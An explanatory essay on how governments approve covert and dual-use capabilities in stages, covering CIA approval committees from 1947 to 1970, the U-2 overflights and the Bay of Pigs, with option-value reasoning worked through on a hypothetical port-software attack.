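# How governments approve covert and dual-use capabilities: staged authorisation and standby, from the early Cold War to advanced AI

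## What staged authorisation and standby mean

Staged authorisation means approving a risky capability one step at a time. Officials allow some acts now and reserve later ones for a new decision, so a government can study a secret weapon without agreeing to build it, or build it without agreeing to use it. A standby capability is one that a government has built and keeps ready but has not yet authorised anyone to use. The A-12, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spy plane, was in this position for part of the 1960s. Since Congress created the CIA in 1947, American officials have used some form of staged authorisation for covert operations, reconnaissance aircraft, pathogen research and cyber weapons, with uneven results. Governments now have to decide whether it suits advanced artificial intelligence.

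A leader who is unsure whether a capability will be needed can put off the dangerous part of the decision and still have the capability ready if a crisis comes. But once it exists, even in reserve, somebody can steal it, expose it or use it without authorisation.

### The vocabulary

Suppose a government wants to be able to stop the cranes at a foreign port by tampering with the software that runs them. Doing so in secret would be a covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The definition excludes activity meant primarily to gather intelligence, as well as traditional diplomatic, military and law-enforcement work. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action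 and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that Congress wrote such definitions partly to settle which of its committees oversees what. They are therefore a poor guide to danger. For example, the definition covers a secret payment to a small foreign newspaper to change its politics, but not a spy flight that could start a crisis.

Plausible deniability means planning an operation so that the government or its leader can credibly deny responsibility for it if it is exposed. The sponsor of the crane attack might use servers rented under a false name, so that its foreign minister could blame criminals. NSC 10/2, a directive of June 1948, made deniability part of the definition of a covert operation, according to the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*.

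In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* traces how the use of deniability changed. It began as a way to protect the United States and its operatives from the consequences of disclosure. Officials later extended it to mask decisions by the president and his senior staff, and subordinates stopped telling their superiors everything so that the superiors could deny knowledge. That habit is hard to combine with a sign-off, meaning a recorded approval by a named official who has the authority to give it, because a better record makes denial less credible.

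Attribution, the target's side of the same problem, means establishing who carried out an act with enough confidence to respond. The port's engineers might find the hostile program in a day and still need a year to show which government wrote it. The program would probably also be a dual-use capability, meaning one with both peaceful and hostile uses, because a tool that finds faults in crane software also helps the port's owner repair them.

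Reversibility is how far one can undo a step after taking it. The cranes can start again tomorrow, but nobody can call back a copy of the program that a rival has taken. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when the available remedies are not enough. Irreversibility comes in degrees. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, a forest cleared for farming may grow back as secondary forest that looks much the same but has a different ecology.

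### Five steps and four answers

The port program would pass through five steps, each of which allows something new and leaves behind something that is hard to take back.

| Step | What approval allows | What still needs a new decision | What is hard to take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Analysts look for weaknesses in the crane software | Writing an attack program | What the analysts have learned |
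| Build | Programmers write the program and test it on a replica | Keeping it in service | A working program that a thief could copy |
| Hold ready | A team keeps the program up to date and operators on call | Entering the port's network | Any leak or theft in the meantime |
| Deploy | Operators plant the program in the network and leave it dormant | Triggering it | Traces that the port's engineers may find |
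| Use | Operators stop the cranes | Anything beyond the approved target | The damage, and whatever the target does in reply |

Real programmes do not always follow this order. A program lying dormant inside the port's network is also on standby, but it is closer to use and easier for the port to discover.

At each step an official can refuse, approve, approve with conditions, or approve readiness only. Conditions might include a spending limit, a ban on touching any other port, or a sunset, which is a date when the approval lapses unless somebody renews it. Approval of readiness alone lets work continue until the capability could be used. For example, an official asked about the build could let programmers finish and maintain the program but forbid anyone to enter the port's network. If asked about use a year later, the same official could reply that the operators should stay on call. Silence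 is a bad answer at any step because subordinates can interpret it as whichever of the four answers they prefer.

Governments also grade approvals by risk. Grading determines who decides, whereas staging determines how much one decision covers, so a project can go to the right official and still receive far too broad an approval. The CIA's clandestine directorate graded approvals in the period that the Church Committee examined. Its deputy director could approve cheap, low-risk projects, while very costly or risky ones went to the CIA's Director. Covert action proposals also needed the consent of the Special Group, a small committee of senior officials. Current American law has limited elements of both grading and staging. When a president considers whether a change in a covert action is significant enough to require notice to Congress, the factors listed in the U.S. Code include risk to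 life and an expansion of authorities for research, development or operations.

### Why waiting can pay

The best-developed argument for deciding in steps comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities with uncertain environmental costs and concluded that in important cases the uncertainty itself is a reason for some restraint. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) state the idea in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*: a rational person who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. They found strong support for it in a laboratory experiment.

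Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form. An owner can develop a tract of land or preserve it, in each of two periods. Development in the first period locks in development in the second. The second period's benefits are uncertain at the start, and the owner learns them when that period opens. An owner who preserves the land at first can then choose with the facts in hand. An analyst who compares only today's averages has in effect chosen already. The difference between the two is the option value:

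option value = E[max(act, refrain)] − max(E[act], E[refrain])

Here E is the probability-weighted average, and "act" and "refrain" are what each course turns out to be worth. The difference is never negative, because choosing the better course in each case does at least as well on average as choosing the same course in every case. This holds whether or not the decision-maker dislikes risk.

The numbers in this version of the port example are invented. Stopping the cranes brings a gain of 100 if an arms shipment is passing through (probability 0.4) and a loss of 80 if the port is handling only food (probability 0.6). Holding the program ready brings a loss of 10 in either case, and operators trigger it only if an arms shipment turns out to be passing through.

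| Choice | Arms shipment (0.4) | Food only (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use now | +100 | −80 | −8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold ready, use only if the facts are good | +90 | −10 | +30 |

An official who could only use the program now or abandon it would abandon it. With the option of keeping it on standby, the same program is worth 30. This is the option value of 40, the average gain from acting only in the good case, minus the 10 spent on readiness. The calculation also assumes that officials will later ignore the 10 already spent. An official who decides to use the program because it was expensive loses the benefit of standby.

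Standby is not always the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), replying to a critic of the theory in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish the option value, which is always positive in the relevant cases, from the net benefit of waiting, which may not be. Immediate and irreversible action can still be the best course. In the port example, it is best when the chance of an arms shipment exceeds 87.5%, because the 80 saved by waiting if there is no shipment then averages less than the 10 lost by waiting. When the chance is below 10%, doing nothing is best. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives much the same rule for firms, which should commit only when they would lose more than they would gain by waiting.

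The option value may also be small. The OECD chapter finds few actual estimates, and in one of them, for tropical forest in Costa Rica, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The probabilities for secret capabilities are usually guesses, so the calculation is better used to identify what a decision depends on than to measure the option value.

### What has to be true for standby to pay

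The example treats the standby stage as harmless apart from its cost. Suppose that exposure during standby would cause a loss of 100, for example by breaking an alliance or leading a rival to build the same thing. The value of holding ready is then 30 minus 100 times the chance of exposure, so at a 30% chance it is no better than doing nothing. This assumes the program remains usable after it becomes known. If exposure also ends any prospect of use, the break-even point drops to about 21%. A 5% chance of exposure each year adds up to just over 30% after seven years. A sunset is useful here because it forces somebody to redo the calculation.

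A more serious problem with applying the forest argument to standby capabilities is that the government waits after it has built something, whereas in the Arrow and Fisher model waiting means leaving the trees alone. For a program that thieves can copy, or a method that scientists cannot unlearn, building it may have been the irreversible step. The same reasoning would then favour delay at the study stage, before the capability exists.

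Waiting must also bring new information to be worthwhile. In the port example, the chance that decisive information arrives in time has to exceed 25%; below that, the 10 is wasted on average. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that delay can eliminate an option as well as shrink its benefits. The original problem can also grow in the meantime, as the OECD chapter notes of climate change, where damage builds up while governments study it.

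Sometimes decision-makers can get the information they need only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and concede that it strengthens the case for going ahead with at least part of a project. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. They think dependent learning is uncommon in environmental decisions, where separate research can usually settle the question. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can vanish when only an irreversible commitment yields information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as his example. Secret capabilities probably raise some questions that research can answer and others that require action. Ordinary intelligence work can establish what is in the port's warehouses, but whether the program would stop the real cranes,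 and only the cranes, may stay unknown until somebody tries it. A sponsor who wants to move to the next step has an incentive to claim that taking it is the only way to learn the missing facts, so officials should ask whether a test on a replica would supply them.

Finally, the sum leaves out the possibility that someone uses the capability without permission. The value of 30 falls by 4.8 for every ten percentage points of chance that operators go ahead when the facts are bad. That reduction depends on the loss of 80, which is an invented figure. Where unauthorised use could start a war or an epidemic, even a very small chance of it is enough to defeat the case for standby. The sum also includes only the harms that officials put into it. If attribution is difficult, the sponsoring government may escape most of the consequences of a mistake while the people who depend on the port still suffer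 them, and a calculation confined to the sponsor's interests will understate the harm of using the capability.

### Why the evidence is mostly American

Testing these assumptions against history means relying on the countries that have opened their files, above all the United States. The Church Committee took sworn testimony from more than 75 witnesses, and in its 1975 interim report to the U.S. Senate it doubted that any other country would have the courage to make such disclosures. The remark is self-praise, but it reflects a real imbalance in what countries have disclosed. The usual definition of covert action, which dominates the debate, is also inspired by the American approach, according to the New Books Network's summary of *Covert Action* (2025). The book, by Long, Cormac and colleagues, examines practice across twenty countries to get away from what its publisher calls a "narrow,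 US-centric lens". American procedures for committee review and sign-off are therefore not a reliable guide to how Moscow, Paris or Beijing makes such decisions.

Even the American record is a skewed sample. Operations tend to become public because they failed, leaked or caused a scandal. A capability that officials rejected at the study stage, or shelved for ten years and then scrapped, leaves journalists and investigators much less to find. Exposed cases are therefore likely to make the procedure look worse than it was. Official declassification can make it look better, because the agencies have a say in what is released. The Church Committee deleted three chapters from its final report at the agencies' request, as well as two sections of the chapter on CIA covert action. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, show that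 the White House and the CIA also worked to restrict what the committee could see.

Some of the evidence no longer exists. In 1967 the CIA made an internal study of assassination allegations. Its Director, Richard Helms, had the working papers destroyed, though the U.S. Senate report notes that he had commissioned the study and preserved it. Deniability also made communication between the CIA and senior officials convoluted and imprecise. When a file holds no signature, the official may have refused, may never have been asked, or may have agreed in a conversation that those present deliberately left unrecorded.

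## From CIA discretion to committee approval, 1947 to 1970

For the first seven years of American covert action, no rule required anyone outside the CIA to sign an approval, so a missing signature from that period is not surprising. The agency's director decided on operations after consulting the State and Defense Departments. In 1955 a committee outside the CIA gained the power to approve or refuse projects, but the director still chose which ones it saw.

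### Consultation without approval

The National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets his chief foreign policy and defence officials, first authorised peacetime covert operations in December 1947. Its directive, NSC 4-A, instructed the CIA's director to run covert psychological operations and to ensure, through liaison with State and Defense, that they fitted American policy, but it set out no procedure for ensuring this. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, had wanted stricter control. Records published by the State Department show that he advised telling the Council frankly, before it voted, that State would want to judge each suggested operation "strictly on its merits", but NSC 4-A gave State no means of insisting on this.

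NSC 10/2 replaced it in June 1948 and extended the CIA's remit to sabotage, economic warfare and support for guerrillas. It also created a panel of representatives from State, Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who met the CIA official in charge of covert operations to review new proposals. In October 1951 NSC 10/5 authorised a worldwide expansion and enlarged the panel. A new Psychological Strategy Board was supposed to determine the "desirability and feasibility" of major programmes. According to the CIA's 1967 paper *Coordination and Policy Approval of Covert Operations*, these arrangements proved cumbersome and potentially insecure, and the smaller panel returned in September 1953.

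These representatives discussed projects but had no authority to approve or reject them, so the director could proceed without their agreement. An objector could presumably still have complained to his own Secretary, who could have gone to the president. The State Department historians conclude that by the end of Harry Truman's presidency, only the CIA's director and the president could order, approve, manage or curtail an operation.

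The Bureau of the Budget provided an outside check by reviewing spending, and directors took certain decisions to the president on their own initiative. Walter Bedell Smith, who became director in 1950, asked the NSC to rule on the proper scale of covert operations, and the CIA's *The Smith Years* (1994) credits him with insisting on high-level political approval. But such approval was an unreliable check because it depended on the director choosing to seek it.

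### The committee gets a vote

Accounts differ on when consultation turned into approval. The State Department's historians date the change to NSC 5412 of March 1954, which on their reading required policy approval from representatives of State, Defense and the president. The CIA paper dates it a year later, to NSC 5412/1. The Church Committee's *The President's Office* does too, but its wording follows the CIA's so closely that it is hardly independent evidence. The later date is more likely. In March 1955 the director briefed a new body, the Planning and Coordination Group, on covert operations he had already approved himself, as one would expect if the group had just taken over responsibility for approving them.

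| Directive | Whom the CIA had to consult | Who could approve |
|---|---|---|
| NSC 4-A, December 1947 | State and Defense, informally | CIA director |
| NSC 10/2, June 1948 | Panel from State, Defense and the Joint Chiefs | CIA director |
| NSC 10/5, October 1951 | Larger panel and the Psychological Strategy Board | CIA director |
| NSC 5412, March 1954 | Operations Coordinating Board, State and Defense | CIA director, on the likelier reading |
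| NSC 5412/1, March 1955 | Planning and Coordination Group | The same group |
| NSC 5412/2, December 1955 | State and Defense | Special Group |
| NSAM 303, June 1964 | No change | Special Group, renamed the 303 Committee |
| NSDM 40, February 1970 | Other interested agencies, if they needed to know | 40 Committee |

NSC 5412/2 (National Security Council, 1955) stayed in force for fourteen years. It made a committee, the Special Group, the "normal channel for giving policy approval" for major covert programmes. The group consisted of a representative of the president and designated officials from State and Defense of at least assistant secretary rank. The directive left two large gaps in the group's power, because it did not define "major" and it applied "except as the President otherwise directs".

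The later name changes had more to do with secrecy than with control. In 1964 a book, *The Invisible Government*, made the Special Group's name public, so the Johnson administration issued a memorandum, NSAM 303, and renamed the group the 303 Committee. After the press mentioned that name too, Richard Nixon's administration renamed it the 40 Committee in 1970, after its own directive, NSDM 40.

### Approval over lunch

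The committee had a vote but did not always use it. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower set up a board of outside consultants on intelligence. *Covert Operations* (Coyne, 1961) collects what the board told Eisenhower over five years. J. Patrick Coyne, the board's executive secretary, compiled the file three weeks after the Bay of Pigs, the CIA's failed invasion of Cuba, so he had some reason to show that the board had given warning. But most of the file is extracts from reports written before the invasion.

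A panel of the board reviewed the Special Group's work in the autumn of 1956. Final approval came at informal lunches, where busy men endorsed the director's proposal, usually without objection. The panel judged this approval pro forma at best. The CIA then ran the project to its end, and its director reported the results to the NSC orally and off the record. In December the full board told Eisenhower that the procedures in NSC 5412/2 were sound but that it could not endorse the way officials were carrying them out. Early in 1957 Coyne wrote that, as far as he knew, the Special Group had not formally approved a single project, more than a year after NSC 5412/2 gave the group that task.

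Coyne also reported an argument for leaving things as they were, because covert operations were "dirty business" and senior officials were better off not knowing about them. He thought this fallacious, since the same officials, including the president, had approved the policy under which the operations took place.

The board wanted joint staffing, in which State and Defense officials would examine a proposal together before their superiors voted on it. The annex to NSC 5412/2 that Eisenhower approved in March 1957 required less. It let the Special Group choose, case by case, between an oral presentation and a written paper, which members had to read and hand back to prevent duplicate files from building up. It also let the Secretary of State alone approve especially sensitive projects without military implications, provided that he told the president. Ten years later the CIA noted that nobody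 had ever used this exception. The board's chairman refused to concur in the annex because it moved away from real joint staffing.

The Special Group began meeting weekly in January 1959, on Eisenhower's order, and decided to re-examine every project the CIA had submitted since 1955. In July 1959 the board was still worried that the only person vetting proposals for the president's national security adviser was a CIA employee, but by early 1960 it was more satisfied. In its last report to Eisenhower, in January 1961, the board said it had been unable to conclude that all the CIA's covert programmes had been worth their risk and cost. General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, delivered the report to the incoming president, John F. Kennedy. Coyne found nothing in the files about what happened to it.

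Kennedy moved the meetings to the White House, where his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, chaired them. In the record of a June 1961 meeting, published by the National Security Archive (2019), Bundy cautioned that "higher authority", the usual euphemism for the president, wanted to review certain proposals first. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, replied that the group should have some latitude to decide within general policy without referring each case upwards.

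By the CIA's own account, the committee did become more active. It questioned, amended and sometimes refused proposals, and it sometimes told the CIA to act over the director's objections. In the first five months of 1964 it approved 23 of 35 proposals, which is some evidence that members were reading them, although a few of the other 12 may still have been pending. The committee still relied on the CIA for information. Until about 1965 its executive assistant was a CIA officer who officially worked for the director, and the State Department notes that members from other agencies often could not judge whether a project was feasible.

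### What the director had to send

Until 1963 there were no fixed criteria for sending a project to the committee, and the director used his own judgement. A later CIA memorandum, quoted by the Church Committee, called the procedures of 1955 to 1963 "somewhat cloudy". Weekly meetings had widened the range of projects submitted, but those the director considered too small or too routine to mention went ahead without the committee's consent.

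In March 1963 an internal CIA instruction made the rules more precise. Political sensitivity would usually be the chief test. An unusually large cost could be enough by itself, and the CIA adopted a threshold of $25,000. The State Department's account adds the level of risk, the chance of success and the potential for exposure. As a general rule, the instruction listed these types of work as needing committee action:

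- political and propaganda programmes to influence parties, groups or particular leaders, including work through labour, student and youth organisations
- economic programmes designed to influence governments or deny strategic advantages to the Soviet bloc
- paramilitary programmes
- the CIA's secret contributions to American plans for the internal defence of other countries

Projects below the cost threshold could still need committee approval if they were sensitive. In July 1972 the 40 Committee approved $20,000 for a gift to placate Jean-Bédel Bokassa, the ruler of the Central African Republic, who had threatened to break off relations after seeing forged documents about CIA plots.

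Approval did not always last for the life of a project. The director had to resubmit a project if it needed a new policy decision or a reaffirmation of the old one, if events had changed enough to justify another look, or if the committee had required resubmission when it first agreed. The director decided whether either of the first two conditions applied. The person who noticed that circumstances had changed was usually running the operation, and so had the least reason to invite a second vote. The 1963 rules had the same weakness when a project was first submitted, because they described what the director should send but left him to decide whether a given project fitted the description.

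### The counts, and the projects nobody counted

The CIA's 1967 paper gives the best available totals. The yearly averages in the table are those totals divided by the number of years in each period, and they are rough because the periods do not have neat start and end dates.

| Period | How approval worked | Projects | Per year, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 to 1952 | Director alone | 81 | 20 |
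| 1953 to 1954 | Director, in coordination with the Psychological Strategy Board or the Operations Coordinating Board | 66 | 33 |
| March 1955 to January 1961 (Eisenhower) | Board or committee approved or reconfirmed | 104 | 18 |
| January 1961 to November 1963 (Kennedy) | Committee approved or reconfirmed | 163 | 57 |
| November 1963 to February 1967 (Johnson) | Committee approved or reconfirmed | 142 | 44 |

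The Church Committee specifies that the director approved the 81 projects on his own authority after coordination with the panels, so "alone" here means that outsiders had heard about the projects but had not voted on them. The rise under Kennedy partly reflects more operations, but officials were also submitting more projects and had begun splitting broad programmes into individual ones. The figures also mix new approvals with renewals. They therefore cannot show that Kennedy ran three times as much covert action as Eisenhower.

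These totals are small compared with the number of CIA projects overall. The Church Committee estimated that the agency had undertaken several thousand since 1961, and that the approval committee had considered only 14% of them case by case. The Kennedy and Johnson totals are consistent with this estimate, since together they come to 305, which is 14% of about 2,200.

A 1963 CIA study compared 550 existing projects with the new submission rules and found that the Special Group had separately approved or reapproved 86 of them (16%) between January and the start of December 1962. In the CIA memorandum, as the Church Committee quotes it, 550 is the number of projects under review. This does not support the National Security Archive's statement that the group approved 550 operations between January 1961 and autumn 1962.

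Most of the gap comes from small projects. Planting a newspaper story or cultivating a local "agent of influence" was cheap and supposedly low in risk, and the CIA approved such projects internally. Some of the rest comes from how projects were counted. The CIA's 1972 covert action manual gave a higher figure for the share of projects that the committee looked at, about a quarter, and defended the practice of not sending it the others. The agency might have a separate project for each of several journalists, while the committee considered the whole propaganda campaign they would take part in. On that view, a project that the committee had not voted on individually could still fall under an approved policy.

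That defence is partly fair, but it assumes that the CIA could tell in advance which projects were harmless. The Church Committee found that the agency had recruited a man with the cryptonym QJ/WIN to spot people with underworld connections in Europe, and later considered using him in a standby capability for assassination. Recruiting one agent would not have seemed to need approval from ministers' deputies. The count also excluded espionage and counterintelligence, even though, as the Church Committee pointed out, paying a dissident leader for information can also support his cause. Large operations could go unreviewed too. In 1970 Nixon ordered the CIA to promote a coup in Chile without telling the approval committee.

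The committee controlled the big decisions that the director recognised as such, unless the president went around it. The 14% figure does not mean that the CIA concealed the other 86% or that the committee supervised them.

### A sunset that depended on the telephone

Staged approval achieves little if nobody reviews old approvals. In October 1969 the Nixon administration required an annual review of every covert action that the 303 Committee had approved, and any operation that went 12 months without one would end automatically. Before this sunset rule, an operation continued unless someone raised a reason to reconsider it.

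The permanent directive was less strict. The White House's *Responsibility for the Conduct, Supervision and Coordination of Covert Action Operations* (1970), the text of NSDM 40, made the CIA's director responsible for ensuring that the 40 Committee reviewed approved programmes each year, but it had no clause ending programmes that missed their review.

The reviews depended on the committee meeting, and after 1971 it rarely did. The Special Group had once met every week. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, held 18 meetings in 1969, 19 in 1970 and 17 in 1971, but the National Security Archive counts no more than one a year for the next three years. Members voted by telephone after couriers delivered the papers. The Church Committee judged that the annual reviews were pro forma, often settled by the same quick calls, and that some operations had lingered for 20 to 25 years.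 It suspected that a few, such as those in Italy, would end only when somebody exposed them.

### The U-2: ten days at a time

Espionage fell outside NSC 5412/2, and Eisenhower kept the most dangerous spying of the period under his own control. The U-2 was a CIA aircraft that took photographs from about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters. Eisenhower approved its construction in November 1954 but reserved for himself the decision to send it over the Soviet Union. In June 1956 he gave the CIA ten days for overflights, including any days that were too cloudy for photography.

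The CIA flew five missions over Soviet territory between 4 and 10 July. Soviet radar tracked the aircraft better than the agency's planners had hoped, and well enough for Moscow to protest on 10 July. Eisenhower then stopped the flights. Staged approval had worked as intended, since the short window revealed the planners' false assumption before the CIA had committed itself to a long campaign. From then on, Eisenhower approved overflights singly or in small batches, often after looking at the proposed routes on a map. A flight over the Soviet Far East in March 1958 brought another protest, and he allowed no more for sixteen months.

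In 1958 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, agreed that Royal Air Force pilots could fly U-2s. He authorised their missions, which included two flights over the Soviet Union, in December 1959 and February 1960. The arrangement appealed to the CIA partly because Macmillan might approve a flight when Eisenhower was reluctant. Eisenhower had accepted the arrangement, but it made his restraint a weaker check on overflights, because his refusal now stopped only American pilots, while Moscow was likely to blame the United States for any U-2 it shot down.

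Eisenhower approved another American flight for the spring of 1960 and extended the deadline when cloud delayed it. On 25 April Goodpaster recorded that the CIA could carry out one more operation before 1 May and none after 1 May, which left it unclear whether a flight on 1 May itself was allowed. A summit with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was due to open in Paris on 16 May. Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan on 1 May, and a Soviet missile brought down his aircraft near Sverdlovsk. The deadline had ensured that the permission would expire before the summit. It had also given the CIA a reason to fly on the last possible day, because waiting for a new decision would probably have meant no flight at all.

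After the loss of an American aircraft in June 1959, the Special Group tightened its rules on reconnaissance and began to examine a monthly programme of flights around the edges of hostile territory. The Church Committee notes that the new procedures did not prevent the U-2 incident the following year. They could hardly have stopped Powers's mission, because the president himself had approved it.

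American officials chose a cover story on the assumption that no pilot would survive to contradict it. They announced that a weather research aircraft had gone missing over Turkey after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. Khrushchev waited until they had committed themselves to this story, then revealed on 7 May that he had Powers alive, along with parts of the aircraft. The State Department then admitted that a flight had probably taken place but denied that anyone in Washington had authorised it. This protected Eisenhower from blame by suggesting that somebody else could send aircraft over a nuclear power without his knowledge.

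Richard Helms, a later CIA director, told the Church Committee that the Special Group served as a "circuit-breaker" to keep the president from being blamed when covert operations went wrong. Eisenhower had no such protection over the U-2 flights. He had set the dates himself, and he could deny responsibility only by claiming that he did not control his own government. On 11 May he publicly defended the flights as a distasteful but vital necessity. Khrushchev demanded an apology in Paris, Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed.

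## Cuba, 1960 to 1962: an invasion that grew and an assassination capability kept in reserve

Eisenhower approved U-2 flights by date and often by route, but he set much looser limits on the covert programme against Cuba, which he approved on 17 March 1960. Over the next thirteen months the CIA turned a plan to support guerrillas into a seaborne invasion at the Bay of Pigs, which Fidel Castro's forces defeated in three days. By then the agency had also begun developing a capability to assassinate foreign leaders, which its officers described as purely preparatory.

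### What Eisenhower approved

The CIA began preparing before it had permission. *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961) traces the project to August 1959, when the head of the agency's paramilitary group discussed creating a force for crises anywhere in Latin America, with Cuba as one of several possible targets. By December the CIA had a plan to train a few Cuban exiles as instructors, and in January 1960 it set up a Cuba branch with 40 posts. The Special Group spent its whole meeting of 14 March on the programme and raised no objection.

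The programme had four parts: an exile political organisation, a propaganda campaign, a secret network inside Cuba and a small paramilitary force outside it. The CIA expected to spend $4.4 million on the programme. The CIA's *A Program of Covert Operations Against the Castro Regime* (1960) describes the paramilitary recruits as cadres who would "organize, train and lead resistance forces" on the island.

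According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1960), Eisenhower insisted that American involvement stay hidden and that only two or three Americans deal with the exiles. He told Dulles, the CIA's director, to go ahead, and asked to hear at the next meeting what sequence of events to expect. Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations, then said he understood that work could start on the exile council and "on other preparations". The memorandum records no limit on the size of the force and no list of changes that would need a new decision.

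### From guerrillas to a landing

In June the CIA told the National Security Council that it wanted at least 500 men, divided into about 25 teams that would train and lead guerrillas. The agency already doubted that a purely clandestine effort could cope with Castro's growing army. A briefing paper for Eisenhower in August went further and included an assault on the Isle of Pines, off Cuba's south coast, followed by an air assault on the Havana area. Nobody had hidden the idea of an attack from the president, but Kirkpatrick found no sign that anyone had approved an invasion force before the Special Group's meetings late in the year.

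The guerrilla plan was failing by then. The first airdrop over Cuba, in September, ended with the capture and execution of a valued agent. The project had only one boat regularly available, while Castro was receiving tens of thousands of tons of arms from the Soviet bloc. On 4 November the Cuba branch ordered a much larger exile force and switched its training to conventional warfare.

The Special Group agreed that the March plan was obsolete but had not chosen another, and some members doubted that anything short of open American force would remove Castro. The group did agree that trained Cubans would be useful whatever the eventual decision, and that the CIA should keep preparing them, but it did not approve their use. At the end of November Eisenhower heard a revised plan for air strikes and a landing by 650 to 700 men, and told the CIA orally to prepare as quickly as possible. The landing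 would come after he left office, so Kennedy would decide whether to use the force.

The Special Group was slower to settle what the force would need. On 8 December it granted one of three CIA requests, the one for flights to drop leaflets. In mid-January it discussed four questions about pilots, air bases and air strikes, and the CIA eventually got clear approval for only one, the use of a port and airfield in Nicaragua. The project's paramilitary chief had strongly recommended abandoning the operation if policy ruled out adequate air support, but officials continued it without promising him that support.

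Kennedy held his first formal meeting on the plan on 28 January 1961, eight days after taking office. He let the preparations continue and sent the plan to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* describes this as the first of several reassessments he required, and notes that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs were sceptical. The Joint Chiefs still evaluated the plan favourably. They assessed a landing near the port of Trinidad, beside the Escambray Mountains, where defeated invaders might have survived as guerrillas.

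In March the State Department objected to the plan on political grounds, and the CIA rewrote it so that the invasion would look like an internal uprising. The new version called for a quiet night landing and an airfield on captured ground that the exiles could fly from. Trinidad lacked a suitable airfield, so the planners moved the landing to the Zapata Peninsula, where swamp cut the beaches off from the interior.

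| Date | What officials had approved | What the CIA was preparing | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1960 | The four-part programme | A small cadre to lead guerrillas | Special Group, Eisenhower |
| August 1960 | No new policy | 500 men for infiltration or invasion | Eisenhower and the Joint Chiefs received briefing papers |
| Early November 1960 | Continued training, with no agreed plan | A larger force with conventional training | Special Group |
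| Late November 1960 | Preparation "with all speed", given orally | Air strikes and a landing by 650 to 700 men | Eisenhower and his advisers |
| January to February 1961 | Continued preparation | A landing near Trinidad | Kennedy, Joint Chiefs |
| March to April 1961 | Mounting the operation, subject to cancellation | A landing at Zapata by about 1,400 men | Kennedy, State Department, Joint Chiefs |

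By the time of the landing, the force had 1,511 men, the Cuba branch had 588 staff, and the cost had passed $46 million, more than ten times the original estimate.

### Cancelling the air strike but not the landing

Kennedy had authorised the CIA to mount the operation while reserving the right to cancel it at any time. State Department records show that at a meeting on 12 April he learned he could stop the preliminary operations until noon on 14 April and the main landing until noon on 16 April. He did not give final approval at the meeting. If he called off the invasion, the CIA planned to tell the exiles at sea that new intelligence had made it inadvisable, then take them to Vieques, an island off Puerto Rico, to disband.

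Shortly after noon on 16 April Bissell checked with Bundy at the White House. Kennedy had not ordered a diversion, so Bissell authorised the landing. When a leader reserves the right to cancel, his silence counts as consent, whereas under the opposite rule nobody may act until an official signs. This arrangement suits a leader who wants to delay a hard decision, but the force keeps moving towards action while he hesitates.

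That evening Kennedy cancelled an air strike planned for dawn on 17 April. Exile pilots had bombed three Cuban airfields on 15 April, and the CIA estimated that they had destroyed half of Castro's air force. The second strike was meant to destroy the rest. Kennedy told Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, to call it off unless there were overriding reasons to go ahead. Rusk passed this on to Bissell and General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, and offered to let them telephone the president. The project's own chiefs had warned Bissell earlier that evening that cancellation would be disastrous, but he and Cabell declined the offer, and Rusk concluded that the strike could not be vital.

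The deadline for stopping the landing had passed about half a day earlier, but nobody had set a deadline for changing the air plan on which the landing depended. Kennedy could therefore still remove an essential part of the operation after it was too late to stop the rest. Kirkpatrick thought officials might have called off the invasion if the decision had come a few hours sooner.

### The Taylor report

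Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor to find out what had gone wrong. In its June memorandum on the causes of failure, Taylor's Cuba Study Group (1961) found that the exiles surrendered on 19 April because they had run out of ammunition, partly because inexperienced troops wasted it but mainly because Castro's aircraft had sunk or driven off the supply ships. Those aircraft had survived because restrictions intended to conceal the American role limited which bombers, bases, pilots and munitions could be used. The group judged that the cancellation of the strike was probably the most serious restriction.

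The memorandum's last paragraph is about the approval process. No one below the president could coordinate the CIA, the State Department and the military. Senior officials gave direction in ad hoc meetings, without considering written operational plans or having their decisions recorded. The CIA had produced three short papers in March and April, but these served mainly as a basis for discussion. The Joint Chiefs said they had received the final plan only orally, so their staff could not examine it properly.

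The study group had a stake in its findings. Besides Taylor, it consisted of Dulles, the president's brother Robert Kennedy, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, who had sat on the Joint Chiefs. The CIA's *The Taylor Committee Investigation of the Bay of Pigs*, a critical history of the inquiry, has an appendix entitled "Protecting the Kennedy Image". Kirkpatrick's survey has the opposite limitation, since he expressly judged only the agency's conduct. Both inquiries criticised the lack of written plans and clear confirmation, and their agreement carries more weight because their limitations differed.

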